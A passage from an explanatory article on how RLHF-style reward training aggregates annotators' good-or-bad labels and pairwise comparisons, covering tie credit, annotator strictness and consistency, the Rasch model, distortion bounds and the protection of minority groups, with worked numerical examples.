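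Outside language, *RENEW* (2026) compared discarding ties with labelling them 0.5 when training models that predict what happens in simple puzzle environments. Neither choice was consistently better, and most differences were within the margin of error. A tie there also meant that two predictions were equally accurate, so discarding ties did not remove any conflicting opinions.

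## Does it matter that some annotators are stricter than others?

Strictness doesn't affect the ranking if every annotator rates every output and ties earn half credit, because each annotator's approved outputs then lead their rejected ones by m/2 points, where m is the number of outputs. Strictness does matter if ties are scored differently, and it matters much more if annotators rate different outputs. In that case, approval voting and Borda scoring can produce opposite rankings, and which is right depends on why the annotators differ.

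### How tie points give some annotators more weight

Strict annotators have more influence if a developer counts only outright wins and gives nothing for a tie. An annotator who approves k of m outputs then gives each approved output m − k points and each rejected output none. With five outputs, an annotator who approves just one gives it a lead of four points, while an annotator who approves four gives each of them a lead of only one.

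If a tie counts as a full win, the bias favours lenient annotators instead. An approved output never loses, so it earns m − 1 points, and a rejected output earns m − k − 1 from its ties with the other rejected ones. The approved output therefore leads by k points. Half credit for a tie averages this rule with the no-credit rule, so the lead is the average of k and m − k, which is m/2 for any k.

In this constructed example, four annotators approve only output a, and six approve b, c, d and e:

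| | a | Each of b, c, d and e |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 4 | 6 |
| Points, wins only | 16 | 6 |
| Points, half credit for ties | 16 | 21 |
| Points, ties as full wins | 16 | 36 |

Output a never ties, so it scores 16 under every rule. The other four outputs tie with one another on every slate, so their scores depend on how much a tie is worth. Approval voting and half-credit Borda scoring both rank b above a, but counting only wins puts a far ahead. Counting ties as full wins gives the same order as approval voting here, but it would not if the group sizes were swapped, with six annotators approving only a and four approving the rest. Output b would then beat a by 34 points to 24, despite having four approvals to a's six.

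In *The Borda Class*, Terzopoulou and Endriss compare the three rules, which they call pessimistic, averaged and optimistic Borda, on ballots that rank a few favourites and leave the rest unranked. In their example, one voter ranks a above b and leaves out c and d, another ranks only b, and a third ranks all four in the order c, d, a, b. Pessimistic Borda gives unranked options no points, and b wins. Averaged Borda gives them the average score of the places they share, and a and b tie for first. Optimistic Borda gives them the highest of those scores, and a and c tie for first. The paper proves that, within a broad family of Borda-like rules, only the averaged version satisfies Young's cancellation requirement.

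### Should a strict annotator's approval count for more?

*Size approval voting* (Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz, 2009) introduced a family of rules that includes the wins-only rule when ratings are good-or-bad. In this family, the weight of an approval depends on how many options the voter approves, and never rises as that number grows. Ordinary approval voting keeps the weight constant. *Voting with Partial Orders* (Endriss and Fioravanti, 2024) describes the opposite family, called anti-size approval rules, which includes counting ties as full wins. Endriss and Fioravanti note that anti-size rules favour voters willing to compromise.

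The same paper gives an argument for equal weights. If a voter withdraws approval from some options, it is natural to require that every other winning option still wins. Endriss and Fioravanti call this requirement strong contraction. They prove that approval voting is the only rule that meets it, treats all voters and all options equally, satisfies consistency, and picks a lone voter's winners from the options that voter approves.

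Suppose an annotator approves x and y, rejects the rest of the slate, including z, and then decides to reject y too. Under the wins-only rule, x's lead over z on that slate grows from m − 2 to m − 1, which could stop z from winning. If ties count as full wins, the lead shrinks from 2 to 1, which could stop x from winning. Unequal weights therefore break the requirement, because the lead changes even though the annotator's opinion of x and z does not. With half credit for ties, the lead stays at m/2.

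The case for giving strict annotators' approvals more weight is strongest when there is one correct answer. *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (Allouche, Lang and Yger, 2021) gives the example of people who listen to a recording and tick every language it might be in. Someone who ticks only Arabic and Hebrew probably knows more than someone who also ticks Persian and Turkish. Whether smaller ballots should count for more depends on how voters make mistakes. Under one model, the answer with the most approvals is the most likely to be correct. Under another, each approval from a voter who ticks k options should have weight 1/k, so that every voter has one vote to split.

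A third model estimates each voter's accuracy, the chance that they label any given option correctly, from the number of options they tick. With six options and only one correct answer, someone who ticks four must have made at least three mistakes. The model gives each approval a weight of about 1.1 if the voter ticks two options, zero if they tick three, and −1.1 if they tick four, so an approval from someone who ticks four counts against the option. The method performed worse when the researchers removed these counterintuitive negative weights by keeping estimated accuracy at one half or above.

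Allouche and colleagues tested these rules on three sets of image-labelling questions about animals, textures and languages. The 1/k rule was slightly more accurate than approval voting on all three, especially with few voters. The individual-accuracy rule was clearly better on animals and languages but no better on textures.

They also report that an option drawn at random from a small ballot was more likely to be correct than one drawn from a large ballot. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Each ballot contains at most one correct answer, so a random draw from a ballot with k ticked options is right at most 1/k of the time. If people who tick one option are right more than half the time, ballots with two ticked options must do worse on this measure, even if they always include the answer.

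Allouche and colleagues point out that the approach fails if non-experts are overconfident while experts are unsure. A more basic problem with rating a language model's outputs is that several can be acceptable at once. An annotator who approves four replies out of five may simply have seen four good replies. The number of approvals is then poor evidence of how much the annotator knows, so there is little reason to weight by it.

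### When annotators rate different outputs

So far, every annotator has rated the same slate. In practice a developer with thousands of outputs will give each annotator only a few, and the two methods then treat strictness very differently. Approval voting averages whatever labels an output receives. Borda scoring compares each label with the same annotator's other labels. With half credit for ties, an output's average credit on one annotator's slate is

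½ + (label for x − annotator's average label for the other outputs)/2

Borda scoring therefore subtracts the annotator's own level of approval, and a raw approval rate does not.

Suppose that a group of strict annotators rates outputs x and w, and an equally large group of lenient annotators rates y and w:

| | x | w | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict group approves | 40% | 10% | not rated |
| Lenient group approves | not rated | 90% | 70% |
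| Approval rate | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Borda score | 0.65 | 0.475 | 0.40 |

Approval voting ranks y first, w second and x third, and Borda scoring gives the reverse order. Pairwise training with half credit gives the same order as Borda scoring here, placing x above w by 0.62 and y below w by 0.41.

If the two groups agree about quality and differ only in how good an output must be for them to approve it, the Borda order is right. The strict group thinks x is better than w, and the lenient group thinks y is worse than w, so x is better than y. Output y has a higher approval rate than x only because lenient people rated it.

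But the groups might be equally strict and disagree only about w. Perhaps w is written in a formal style that one group dislikes and the other loves. If everyone had rated everything, x would have had a 40% approval rate in both groups and y a 70% rate, so the approval order is right. Borda scoring gets the order wrong here because x is compared with w only among people who dislike w, and y only among people who love it.

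The ratings in the table fit both explanations equally well. To find out which is correct, the developer needs some strict annotators to rate y and some lenient ones to rate x.

Borda scoring can also go wrong when all annotators are equally strict, because an annotator's level of approval depends on the outputs they saw. Suppose one output has a 90% approval rate but always appears alongside outputs with a 95% rate, while another has a 50% rate and always appears alongside outputs with a 10% rate. The first gets a Borda score of 0.475 and the second gets 0.70. The first scores lower because Borda scoring discounts high approval across a slate as if it came from a lenient annotator, even when the outputs are good. The Bradley–Terry model can partly correct for this because it accounts for the strength of each output's rivals, but only if other comparisons connect the two slates.

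### A model in which strictness cancels

The usual way to separate quality from strictness is the Rasch model, which the psychologists who design tests have used since 1960. Each output x has a quality q(x), each annotator has a strictness s, and

probability that the annotator approves x = σ(q(x) − s)

In an exam, q would be a student's ability and s a question's difficulty. *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (Yang and Ma, 2024) also mentions product reviews, where the model can be used to estimate how popular the products are. The model assumes that labels are independent given an output's quality and an annotator's strictness.

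Now take one annotator who rates both x and y. The probability that they approve x and reject y is σ(q(x) − s) × (1 − σ(q(y) − s)), and swapping x and y gives the probability of the reverse. Since σ(t)/(1 − σ(t)) = exp(t), dividing one by the other gives

exp(q(x) − s) ÷ exp(q(y) − s) = exp(q(x) − q(y))

If an annotator gives x and y different labels, x is the one labeled good with probability σ(q(x) − q(y)), however strict the annotator is. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with quality as the reward, so a developer who discards the ties and fits a Bradley–Terry model recovers the true gaps in quality, given enough data.

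Suppose that x has quality 1 and y has quality 0:

| Annotator's strictness | Approves x | Approves y | Labels differ | x wins when labels differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (lenient) | 95% | 88% | 16% | 73% |
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| 2 (strict) | 27% | 12% | 32% | 73% |

An annotator's strictness affects how often they rate the two outputs differently, but not which output they rate higher when they do. Very lenient and very strict annotators mostly give both outputs the same rating, so the developer needs more of their ratings to get the same number of comparisons that aren't ties.

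If these three types of annotator are equally common and rate both outputs, every method ranks x first, but the size of the gap depends on the method. Discarding ties gives the correct gap of 1. Pointwise training with cross-entropy gives 0.62, because taking the log-odds of average approval rates produces a smaller gap than averaging the log-odds. Half-credit pairwise training gives 0.30.

When slates are incomplete, giving half credit for ties shrinks the estimated quality gaps and can reverse a ranking. Suppose x has quality 2, z has quality 1, and each is compared only with w, which has quality 0. Very lenient annotators compare x with w, approving x 99.3% of the time and w 95.3% of the time. More typical annotators compare z with w, approving z 73% of the time and w 50% of the time. Half credit puts x above w by 0.08 and z above w by 0.47, so z ranks above x. Discarding ties gives the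 true gaps of 2 and 1.

If strictness is the only difference between the groups, the model also fills in the missing cells of the earlier table. The lenient group would approve x 98% of the time, and the strict group would approve y 3% of the time. With complete ratings, the approval rates would be 69% for x, 50% for w and 36% for y, which is the Borda order.

### Telling strictness from disagreement

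The guarantee depends on all annotators having the same q. Some may be stricter than others, but their probabilities of approving each output must rank the outputs in the same order. If annotators disagree about what makes an output good, discarding ties can reverse the approval order, as in the 15-annotator counterexample in the previous section.

A developer can check for this by grouping annotators by how many outputs they approve. Under the Rasch model, output x should win about the same share of its comparisons with output y in each group, excluding ties. The counterexample fails this test because x beats y 6 to 0 among annotators who approve one output but loses 5 to 0 among those who approve two, a reversal that differences in strictness can't explain.

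How to treat ties therefore depends on how the developer expects annotators to differ. With complete slates, giving ties half credit guarantees the approval order however annotators disagree. Discarding ties recovers quality from incomplete slates too, but only if strictness is the main way annotators differ. When slates are incomplete and annotators also disagree about quality, neither method has a guarantee.

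### Estimating quality from sparse ratings

Another method keeps all the labels and estimates every output's quality and every annotator's strictness together. Yang and Ma note that when the number of outputs is fixed, the quality estimates don't converge to the truth, even with unlimited annotators. Each new annotator adds another strictness to estimate, with only a few labels to estimate it from.

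The error is easy to calculate when each annotator rates two outputs. Annotators who give both outputs the same label get an infinite strictness, positive or negative, and have no effect on the fit. For the rest, the best-fitting strictness is exactly halfway between the two qualities, so the model predicts that they approve x with probability σ(gap/2). The true probability is σ(gap), so the fitted gap has to be twice the real one to match the data.

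Yang and Ma avoid estimating strictness. Their method randomly splits each annotator's rated outputs into pairs, discards pairs with equal labels, and records a winner for each remaining pair. It then pools the comparisons from all annotators and fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

Each label appears in only one pair, so the comparisons are statistically independent. If the method used every possible pair, an annotator who approved one output and rejected three would supply three comparisons that all depend on the same approval. Random pairing discards some information, but the developer can recover most of it by repeating the procedure with new pairings and averaging the results.

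Yang and Ma prove that the largest error in any output's estimated quality shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(annotators per output). This is the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on how widely quality and strictness vary. Annotators need to rate only two outputs each on average, as long as enough annotators rate each output. Someone who rates only one output contributes nothing, so the method can't use most feedback from chatbot users.

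In simulations with 50 outputs and 10,000 annotators, each rating about five outputs, averaging over repeated pairings was as accurate as using all the pairs, and sometimes slightly more accurate. It was also more accurate than an earlier method based on a random walk between outputs. The simulated ratings were drawn from the Rasch model, so these results show how efficiently the method uses ratings when the model is true. They don't test how well the model describes annotators.

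### Assigning outputs at random

Assigning annotators to outputs at random keeps differences in strictness from biasing approval rates, and it doesn't require a model of the annotators. In the example with x, w and y, the approval rates are misleading only because the strict group rated x and the lenient group rated y. If the developer had drawn each output's annotators at random from both groups, their average strictness would have been about the same for every output, and each approval rate would have been an unbiased estimate of the rate in the whole population.

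The remaining noise depends on how the developer draws annotators. If every label comes from a newly drawn annotator, mixing strict and lenient people adds nothing to the usual sampling error, since each label for x is still a 1 with probability A(x). But developers often have one small panel rate a whole batch of outputs. If the panel happens to be strict, every output in the batch gets a low approval rate. Comparing outputs within the batch helps, but adding more outputs to it doesn't.

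Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, ask what random assignment can achieve when annotators' scales differ arbitrarily. In the simplest version, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. If one reviewer scores everything between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2, the second reviewer's item always gets the higher score, so picking the higher-scoring item is no better than tossing a coin. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule is guaranteed to beat a coin toss in every such case.

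A randomized rule can pick the better item more than half the time, even when one reviewer is more generous than the other. It picks the item with the higher score with a probability that starts at one half and rises with the gap between the scores. Suppose two items are worth 0.8 and 0.2, each reviewer scores one of them, and the generous reviewer adds 1. If that reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.2, a gap of 1.6 in the right direction. Otherwise the scores are 1.2 and 0.8, a gap of 0.4 in the wrong direction. With one of Wang and Shah's suggested formulas, the rule is right 81% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second, or 58% overall if the two cases are equally likely.

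This robustness reduces accuracy when both reviewers are perfectly calibrated. In that case, always choosing the higher score makes no mistakes, while the randomised rule with that formula removes only about 25% of the errors that guessing would make.

Wang and Shah show that comparing items' average or median scores isn't guaranteed to beat a coin toss, however many reviewers there are. One reviewer with extreme scores can determine which item has the higher average.

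Their theorems assume that a reviewer always gives a better item a higher score, so they don't cover good-or-bad ratings, where an annotator can approve both outputs. But the restriction to two labels also removes the extreme scores that cause the trouble. Suppose two annotators agree on which output is better but set different bars for approval. We assign one output to each at random, then choose the approved output, or toss a coin if the labels match. The chance of choosing the better output is ½, plus ¼ for each annotator whose bar falls between the two outputs, so the rule never does worse than guessing. With many annotators, each output's approval rate settles close to its population value, which can't be lower for the better output.

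### Correcting for each annotator

If outputs have already gone to different annotators without random assignment, the developer can try to estimate each annotator's strictness and correct for it. Researchers who study human scoring usually do this with the many-facet Rasch model, which adds a "severity" parameter for each rater to models of tests. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the model to ratings of hate speech, where a more severe rater needs stronger evidence before calling a comment hateful. The model places comments and raters on the same log-odds scale.

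Some evidence suggests that differences in strictness are large and stable enough to be worth correcting. *VetScore* (2026) fitted a version of the model to students' and practising vets' judgments of how harmful false claims about animal health could be. The annotators' thresholds differed substantially, and the paper concludes that most of the disagreement came from systematic differences in how people used the scale rather than inconsistent scoring. One practising vet was an outlier who agreed less with several of the others.

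Automated judges have the same problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had language models score essays more than 100,000 times, with every judge scoring every essay, and tested whether strictness shifted between versions of a model. In four of five comparisons between versions, agreement with human scores changed along with strictness. Updating a judge partway through collecting labels may therefore also change its strictness, which would put scores from before and after the update on different scales.

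Correcting for strictness is difficult when each annotator has given only a few ratings. If the panel approves 60% of outputs on average and a new annotator approves one of their first four, they may be strict, or they may have seen three bad outputs. A common compromise is shrinkage, which moves each annotator's estimated approval rate towards the panel's average, and further when they have given fewer ratings. For example, giving the panel's average the weight of 16 ratings would change this annotator's estimated rate from 25% to 53%. *PEBS* (2026) applies shrinkage of this kind to reward models trained on scores from 0 to 100. It argues that simply pooling such scores fits the model to an average rater who matches no actual person. The method needs a stable identifier for each annotator, which a public dataset may not include.

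A poor correction for strictness can be worse than none. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, program chair of the 2012 ICML conference, who tried adjusting reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". They suggest that such corrections fail because real differences between reviewers are more complex than the models allow, and because there are often too few scores to estimate the parameters.

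*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that standard models usually give each rater one severity for everything they rate, and assume that it doesn't depend on the order in which they work. But an annotator could be strict about medical answers and relaxed about jokes, or grow more lenient over a long shift. Adjusting all of this annotator's ratings by the same amount would leave the medical answers scored too low and the jokes too high.

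Developers can also try to control strictness while collecting labels. Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015), in *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, designed a payment scheme for workers who tick every label that might be correct for an image. On questions whose answers the developer already knows, workers lose a fixed fraction of their bonus for each wrong label they tick, and the whole bonus if they leave out a correct one.

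If the fraction is 20%, a worker who has ticked an option they think is 60% likely to be correct gains by ticking another only if they think it is more than 15% likely to be correct. A higher fraction raises this threshold for every worker. The scheme needs questions with a single known answer, so it would suit factual checks better than judgments about tone or helpfulness.

Whether to correct for annotators' strictness depends on what the developer wants to know. Differences in strictness get in the way when the goal is to find the better of two outputs. But the share of users who will find an output acceptable depends on how strict those users are, so removing strictness from the labels makes predictions of that share worse. A developer who wants to predict it should leave the labels uncorrected and recruit annotators who are as strict as the users.

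## What if some annotators choose more consistently than others?

When annotators compare outputs in a separate task, Borda scoring gives more weight to annotators who choose more consistently. The Borda ranking can then differ from the approval ranking, even if every annotator judges every output and sorts outputs only into good and bad.

### How consistency turns into weight

Suppose an annotator approves x and rejects y. When they compare the two, they pick x with probability σ(g), where g is the gap they perceive. If g is 0, they pick each with probability 1/2, and if g is large, they almost always pick x. When two outputs have the same label, they choose between them with equal probability, which amounts to giving each half credit.

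With a(x) again standing for the annotator's label for x, the chance that they pick x over y is

½ + w × (a(x) − a(y))/2, where w = 2σ(g) − 1

The weight w is 0 for someone who chooses at random and close to 1 for someone who rarely makes a mistake. Averaging over annotators and alternatives gives the same formula for B(x) as before, except that each approval counts as w instead of 1. With direct labels, every annotator counts equally.

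In this constructed example, the larger group perceives a small gap and the smaller group a large one:

| | Approve only x | Approve only y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators | 60% | 40% |
| Perceived gap g | 0.5 | 3 |
| Chance of picking the approved output | 62% | 95% |
| Weight w | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Share × weight | 0.15 | 0.36 |

Approval voting favours x by 60% to 40%. In comparisons, the larger group picks x 62.2% of the time and the smaller group picks it 4.7% of the time, so x wins 0.6 × 0.622 + 0.4 × 0.047 = 39% overall. Pairwise training therefore gives y the higher reward, by 0.44, and more comparisons from the same population wouldn't change that. Because the smaller group chooses more consistently, each of its members counts for as much as 3.7 members of the larger one. For x to get the higher reward, the larger group would have to pick it about 80% of the time.

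If everyone perceives the same gap, w is the same for everyone and the order can't change, although the win rates move closer to one half. With g = 0.5 for both groups, x would win 52% of comparisons instead of 60%. Unequal gaps also don't change the order if they are unrelated to opinions, so that the people who approve x are as decisive on average as the people who approve y. Similarly, Xing reports that equal attention to every comparison only rescales the rewards, but uneven attention can reverse the ranking that people would give on reflection.

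Comparisons computed from recorded ratings avoid these weights, but the ratings may contain mistakes of their own.

### Mistakes in the labels

Suppose that an annotator records the wrong label with probability e, whichever output they are rating. An output they approve gets a 1 with probability 1 − e, and an output they reject gets a 1 with probability e. On average, the recorded label is

e + (1 − 2e) × a(x)

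The first term is the same for every output, so it doesn't affect the order. In the second, the annotator's opinion has a weight of 1 − 2e. Someone who mislabels 10% of outputs has a weight of 0.8, and someone who labels at random has a weight of 0.

The weight in comparisons follows the same rule, because an annotator picks the wrong output with probability 1 − σ(g), and one minus twice that probability is 2σ(g) − 1. Direct counting therefore treats people equally only if they label with equal accuracy. If the 60% who approve x mislabel one output in five and the 40% who approve y make no mistakes, x gets 48% of recorded approvals and y gets 52%. In this example, the order reverses whenever the first group's error rate is above one in six.

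Real ratings can be very inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets in which people scored prompts or replies from 0 to 100. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls, and 0 to the same request in different words. When annotators scored pairs of equivalent prompts, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

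Consistency was also correlated with opinion. In the dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of annotators gave scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This link could be partly mechanical, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, a developer can't assume that the effects of unequal consistency will cancel out. Annotators' demographics, ideology and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in consistency, so there is no simple way to screen for it.

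### A fault, or a measure of how much people care?

A common statistical model treats the gap g as the annotator's reliability multiplied by the difference in value between the two outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes several studies that give each annotator such a reliability parameter. The outcome of a single comparison depends only on the product of the two factors, so the people with g = 3 in the example could care six times as much as the others, or they could care equally and be six times as reliable.

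If the difference is one of reliability, the extra weight is a fault. Those who approve x may be tired, or working in a second language, and none of that makes their wishes less important. Pairwise training would then count them at about a quarter of their number without anyone having decided to do so. (The weighting would be reasonable if all the annotators were trying to answer the same factual question, where accurate people should count for more.)

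Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some responses express no preference at all, and that developers should exclude them or give them less weight. That seems right for the three scores of the "Hello" reply. It is riskier for inconsistent answers to hard moral questions, which Ghafouri and colleagues agree still carry some information about what people value. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

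If some annotators choose more consistently because they care more, there is a justification for giving them extra weight. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue that a single model serving several types of user should maximise the average of their rewards. Comparisons can't reveal a constant added to all of one type's rewards. These unknown constants don't affect how models rank by average reward, but they can change how models rank by the reward of the worst-off type. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of rewards give rankings that don't depend on the constants, and they consider equal weights the natural choice. They add that how to combine rewards is a social and policy question as well as a technical one.

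By that standard, y is the better output in the 60–40 example, because the gaps add up to 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 in favour of y and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 in favour of x. Borda scoring correctly picks y, while approval voting picks x.

But w is only a rough measure of caring because it can't exceed 1:

| Gap g | Chance of picking the approved output | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 |
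| 3 | 95% | 0.91 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.995 |

When the utility gap g is small, an annotator's weight w is roughly g/2, so someone who cares twice as much gets nearly twice the weight. Between gaps of 3 and 6, the weight rises by only a tenth. Borda scoring therefore comes close to averaging utilities when everyone's choices are noisy, and to giving each annotator an equal vote when everyone's choices are consistent.

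An example from Shirali and colleagues shows the effect of this limit. For 90% of users, one response is worth 1 and the other 0.5. The remaining 10% find the first response offensive, so for them it is worth −10, while the second is still worth 0.5. On average the first response is worth −0.1, so the second is better. If each user approved only the response they preferred, the offensive one would win by 90% to 10%. In comparisons it wins 56% of the time. The gap in value between the two responses is 21 times as large for the offended users as for everyone else, but their weight is only about four times as large, so the offensive response still wins by a smaller margin.

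### How much value can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad this can get, using the same model as the earlier bound on Borda scoring. A user's gap between two outputs is η times the difference in utility, and that difference is at most 1. Because η is the same for everyone, the analysis assumes that more decisive people care more. The loss is the highest average utility of any output, divided by the average utility of the output that a method selects.

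They prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a loss smaller than

(η/2) ÷ (2σ(η) − 1)

when there are many outputs. The denominator is the weight of a user with the largest possible gap. The numerator is the weight that user would have if weights kept growing in proportion to the gap. So the unavoidable loss comes entirely from the levelling-off in the table above. Borda scoring's loss is never more than the square of this quantity:

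| η | Smallest loss any method can guarantee | Upper limit on Borda's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When η is large, the earlier lower bound on Borda's worst case is about η, roughly twice the smallest possible loss, which Nash learning achieves.

In the proof, each user assigns outputs only two values. A small minority values one output, a, at 1 and everything else at 0, while the majority values a at 0 and everything else at some small amount. Suppose η = 5, the minority is 20% of users, and the small amount is 0.1. Multiplied by η, the minority's gap is 5 and the majority's is 0.5, and a wins almost exactly half of its comparisons with each of the others. Since all pairs of outputs split about evenly, no method can tell which output is a. Yet a is worth 0.2 on average and every other output 0.08, so a method that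 guesses wrong loses a factor of 2.5 in average value.

Direct labels can do much worse. Suppose 51% of people value x at 0.01 and y at 0, the other 49% value y at 1 and x at 0, and each person approves only the output they prefer. Approval voting then chooses x, although y is worth 96 times as much on average. This ratio grows without limit as the 0.01 shrinks. Borda scoring has the same problem if people always pick the output they prefer. The limits in the table exist only because people with weak preferences sometimes choose the output they like less, and how often they do so gives some information about how weak their preferences are.

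The limit on Borda's loss also assumes that the trained model is free to produce the top-ranked output. When drift is limited, Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss from pairwise training can grow exponentially with η. In an example that fits their construction, η = 10 and nearly everyone values output c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while 0.02% of users value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because those few users strongly prefer it.

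If c appears in the comparisons 25,000 times as often as a or b, those rare wins determine the rewards, and b gets a higher reward than a. Suppose the original model almost never writes c, and the drift limit prevents training from changing that. Training then moves probability from a to b, although a is worth 500 times as much on average. If the developer can pair outputs in any pattern, the loss has no upper limit. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under the drift limit because it optimises directly against every policy within that limit.

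### Finding out how strong a preference is

Developers can estimate an annotator's g by asking them to repeat a comparison. If they want annotators to have equal votes, they can then keep each annotator's majority choice, which moves all the weights towards 1. To measure how much annotators care instead, they can estimate the gaps and average them.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study the second approach. The obvious method, which estimates each person's gap, caps it at the largest possible value, and averages the results, has an error that adding more people doesn't remove, because someone whose true gap is at the cap can only be underestimated. The number of repeats needed grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the developer wants to detect.

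A better method replaces the log-odds of a person's record with a difference of harmonic sums. For four wins out of five, it gives (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) − 1 = 1.08 instead of log 4 = 1.39, and for five out of five it gives 2.28 instead of infinity. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of repeats, so the number of repeats needed grows only with log(1/Δ). Aiyer and Shao prove that this is the best possible rate.

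Even a few repeats may be hard to get. Aiyer and Shao cite an early Chatbot Arena dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each. Their method treats repeated answers as independent, an assumption that fails if people remember what they said. Like Gölz and colleagues, they also assume that everyone has the same, known reliability. Repeating a comparison gives a more precise estimate of g but doesn't separate how much someone cares from how reliably they answer.

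Shirali and colleagues use agreement between different types of user instead. Suppose that one person of each type judges the same pair, and the developer keeps the result only if they all agree. The odds of agreeing on x rather than y are the product of everyone's individual odds, so the log-odds are the sum of their gaps, with no levelling-off. With one person from each group in the 60–40 example, the sum is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. (Matching the groups' sizes would take three people from one and two from the other.)

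The drawback is that this method discards all disagreements. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any training penalty of this kind must do this to reliably find the best policy. In a test with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text, the method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. But the researchers kept drawing judgments on each pair until all three types agreed, so the better model also required far more labelling.

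Response times might be a source of information that is easier to collect. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, although a quick answer can also come from an annotator who is rushing. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how to use response times to recover the average preference of a mixed, anonymous group, but standard datasets don't yet record them.

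### A minority that both rules exclude

Suppose 51% of annotators approve only x, 49% approve only y, and everyone is equally decisive. Approval voting and Borda scoring both rank x first. A developer who always serves the output with the highest reward will serve x every time, and 49% of people will never get an answer they find acceptable. Nash learning without a drift penalty also leads to x every time. A strong drift penalty makes the result less extreme, but only because it keeps the model close to whatever it wrote before.

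Tossing a coin between x and y would lower the average approval rate by one percentage point, from 51% to 50%, and raise the minority's from 0% to 50%. Neither rule would lead to this, because each selects a single best output. Weighting by decisiveness doesn't protect minorities either. If the 49% were much more decisive than the 51%, pairwise training would favour y, and the majority's approval rate would be 0%.

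An overall approval rate can't even show whether a group is losing out. These two populations give x the same rate:

| Approval of x | Group 1 (51% of people) | Group 2 (49% of people) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion follows group lines | 100% | 0% | 51% |
| Opinion cuts across groups | 51% | 51% | 51% |

Approval rates for each group would distinguish them and let a developer require that every group accept an output at least, say, 40% of the time. Shirali and colleagues objected to looking at the worst-off type because comparisons leave each type's rewards without a common zero point. Labels have an advantage here because approval rates do have one, although differences in strictness still affect what the rates mean. In the 51–49 case, no single output would meet this requirement, so the developer would have to mix x and y or give different people different answers.

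*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) takes the last approach. If two equally common types of user each value a different output at 1 and the other at 0, any policy that treats everyone alike has an average utility of ½, while a policy that uses each user's type can achieve 1. Gölz and colleagues proved a guarantee for the whole population. The paper's algorithm, which learns from one comparison per user, extends that guarantee to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. If a group's members share a favourite output that the drift limit allows, the group's loss approaches zero as the data grow.

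In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the loss in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without group information. The method needs more data when the smallest group is smaller, and it requires each user's group memberships when responding to them. It protects only the groups on the developer's list, so it could still fail to protect a minority spread thinly across all of them.

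## What changes when opinions are graded rather than two-valued?

When opinions are graded, approval voting on good-or-bad labels and Borda scoring on people's full preferences can rank outputs in opposite orders. An annotator who finds one answer excellent and another adequate has to label each one good or bad, usually by approving everything above some threshold. If the developer computes comparisons from the labels, the two rules still agree, because the labels have only two levels. The rules can disagree if annotators compare outputs directly, since they may prefer one of two outputs that they gave the same label.

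### The college-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers, who are mostly from high-income families, whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The answers become slightly better for most users but much worse for the students who need the grant to afford college.

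Suppose that 80% of users are high-income, and that users would grade two answers from 0 to 10 as follows (the grades are invented for illustration):

| Users | Answer with grant information | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (high-income) | 8 | 9 |
| 20% (low-income) | 9 | 2 |
| Average grade | 8.2 | 7.6 |

If users choose between the answers, the one without grant information wins by 80 to 20, and pairwise training gives it a reward 1.39 higher than the other's. But its average grade is lower, because the majority prefers it only slightly while the minority strongly prefers the other answer.

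Now suppose that users label the answers instead, and approve anything they grade at 5 or above. The 80% approve both answers and the 20% approve only the informative one, so the informative answer gets 100% approval and the other gets 80%. Comparisons computed from these labels give the same order. The answers tie for 80% of users and the informative one wins for the other 20%, so its win rate is 60% if a tie counts as half a win.

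Moving the bar can reverse this result without any change in what users think of the answers:

| Lowest grade that users approve | Approve informative answer | Approve other answer | Informative answer's win rate, from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 to 8 | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| 9 | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

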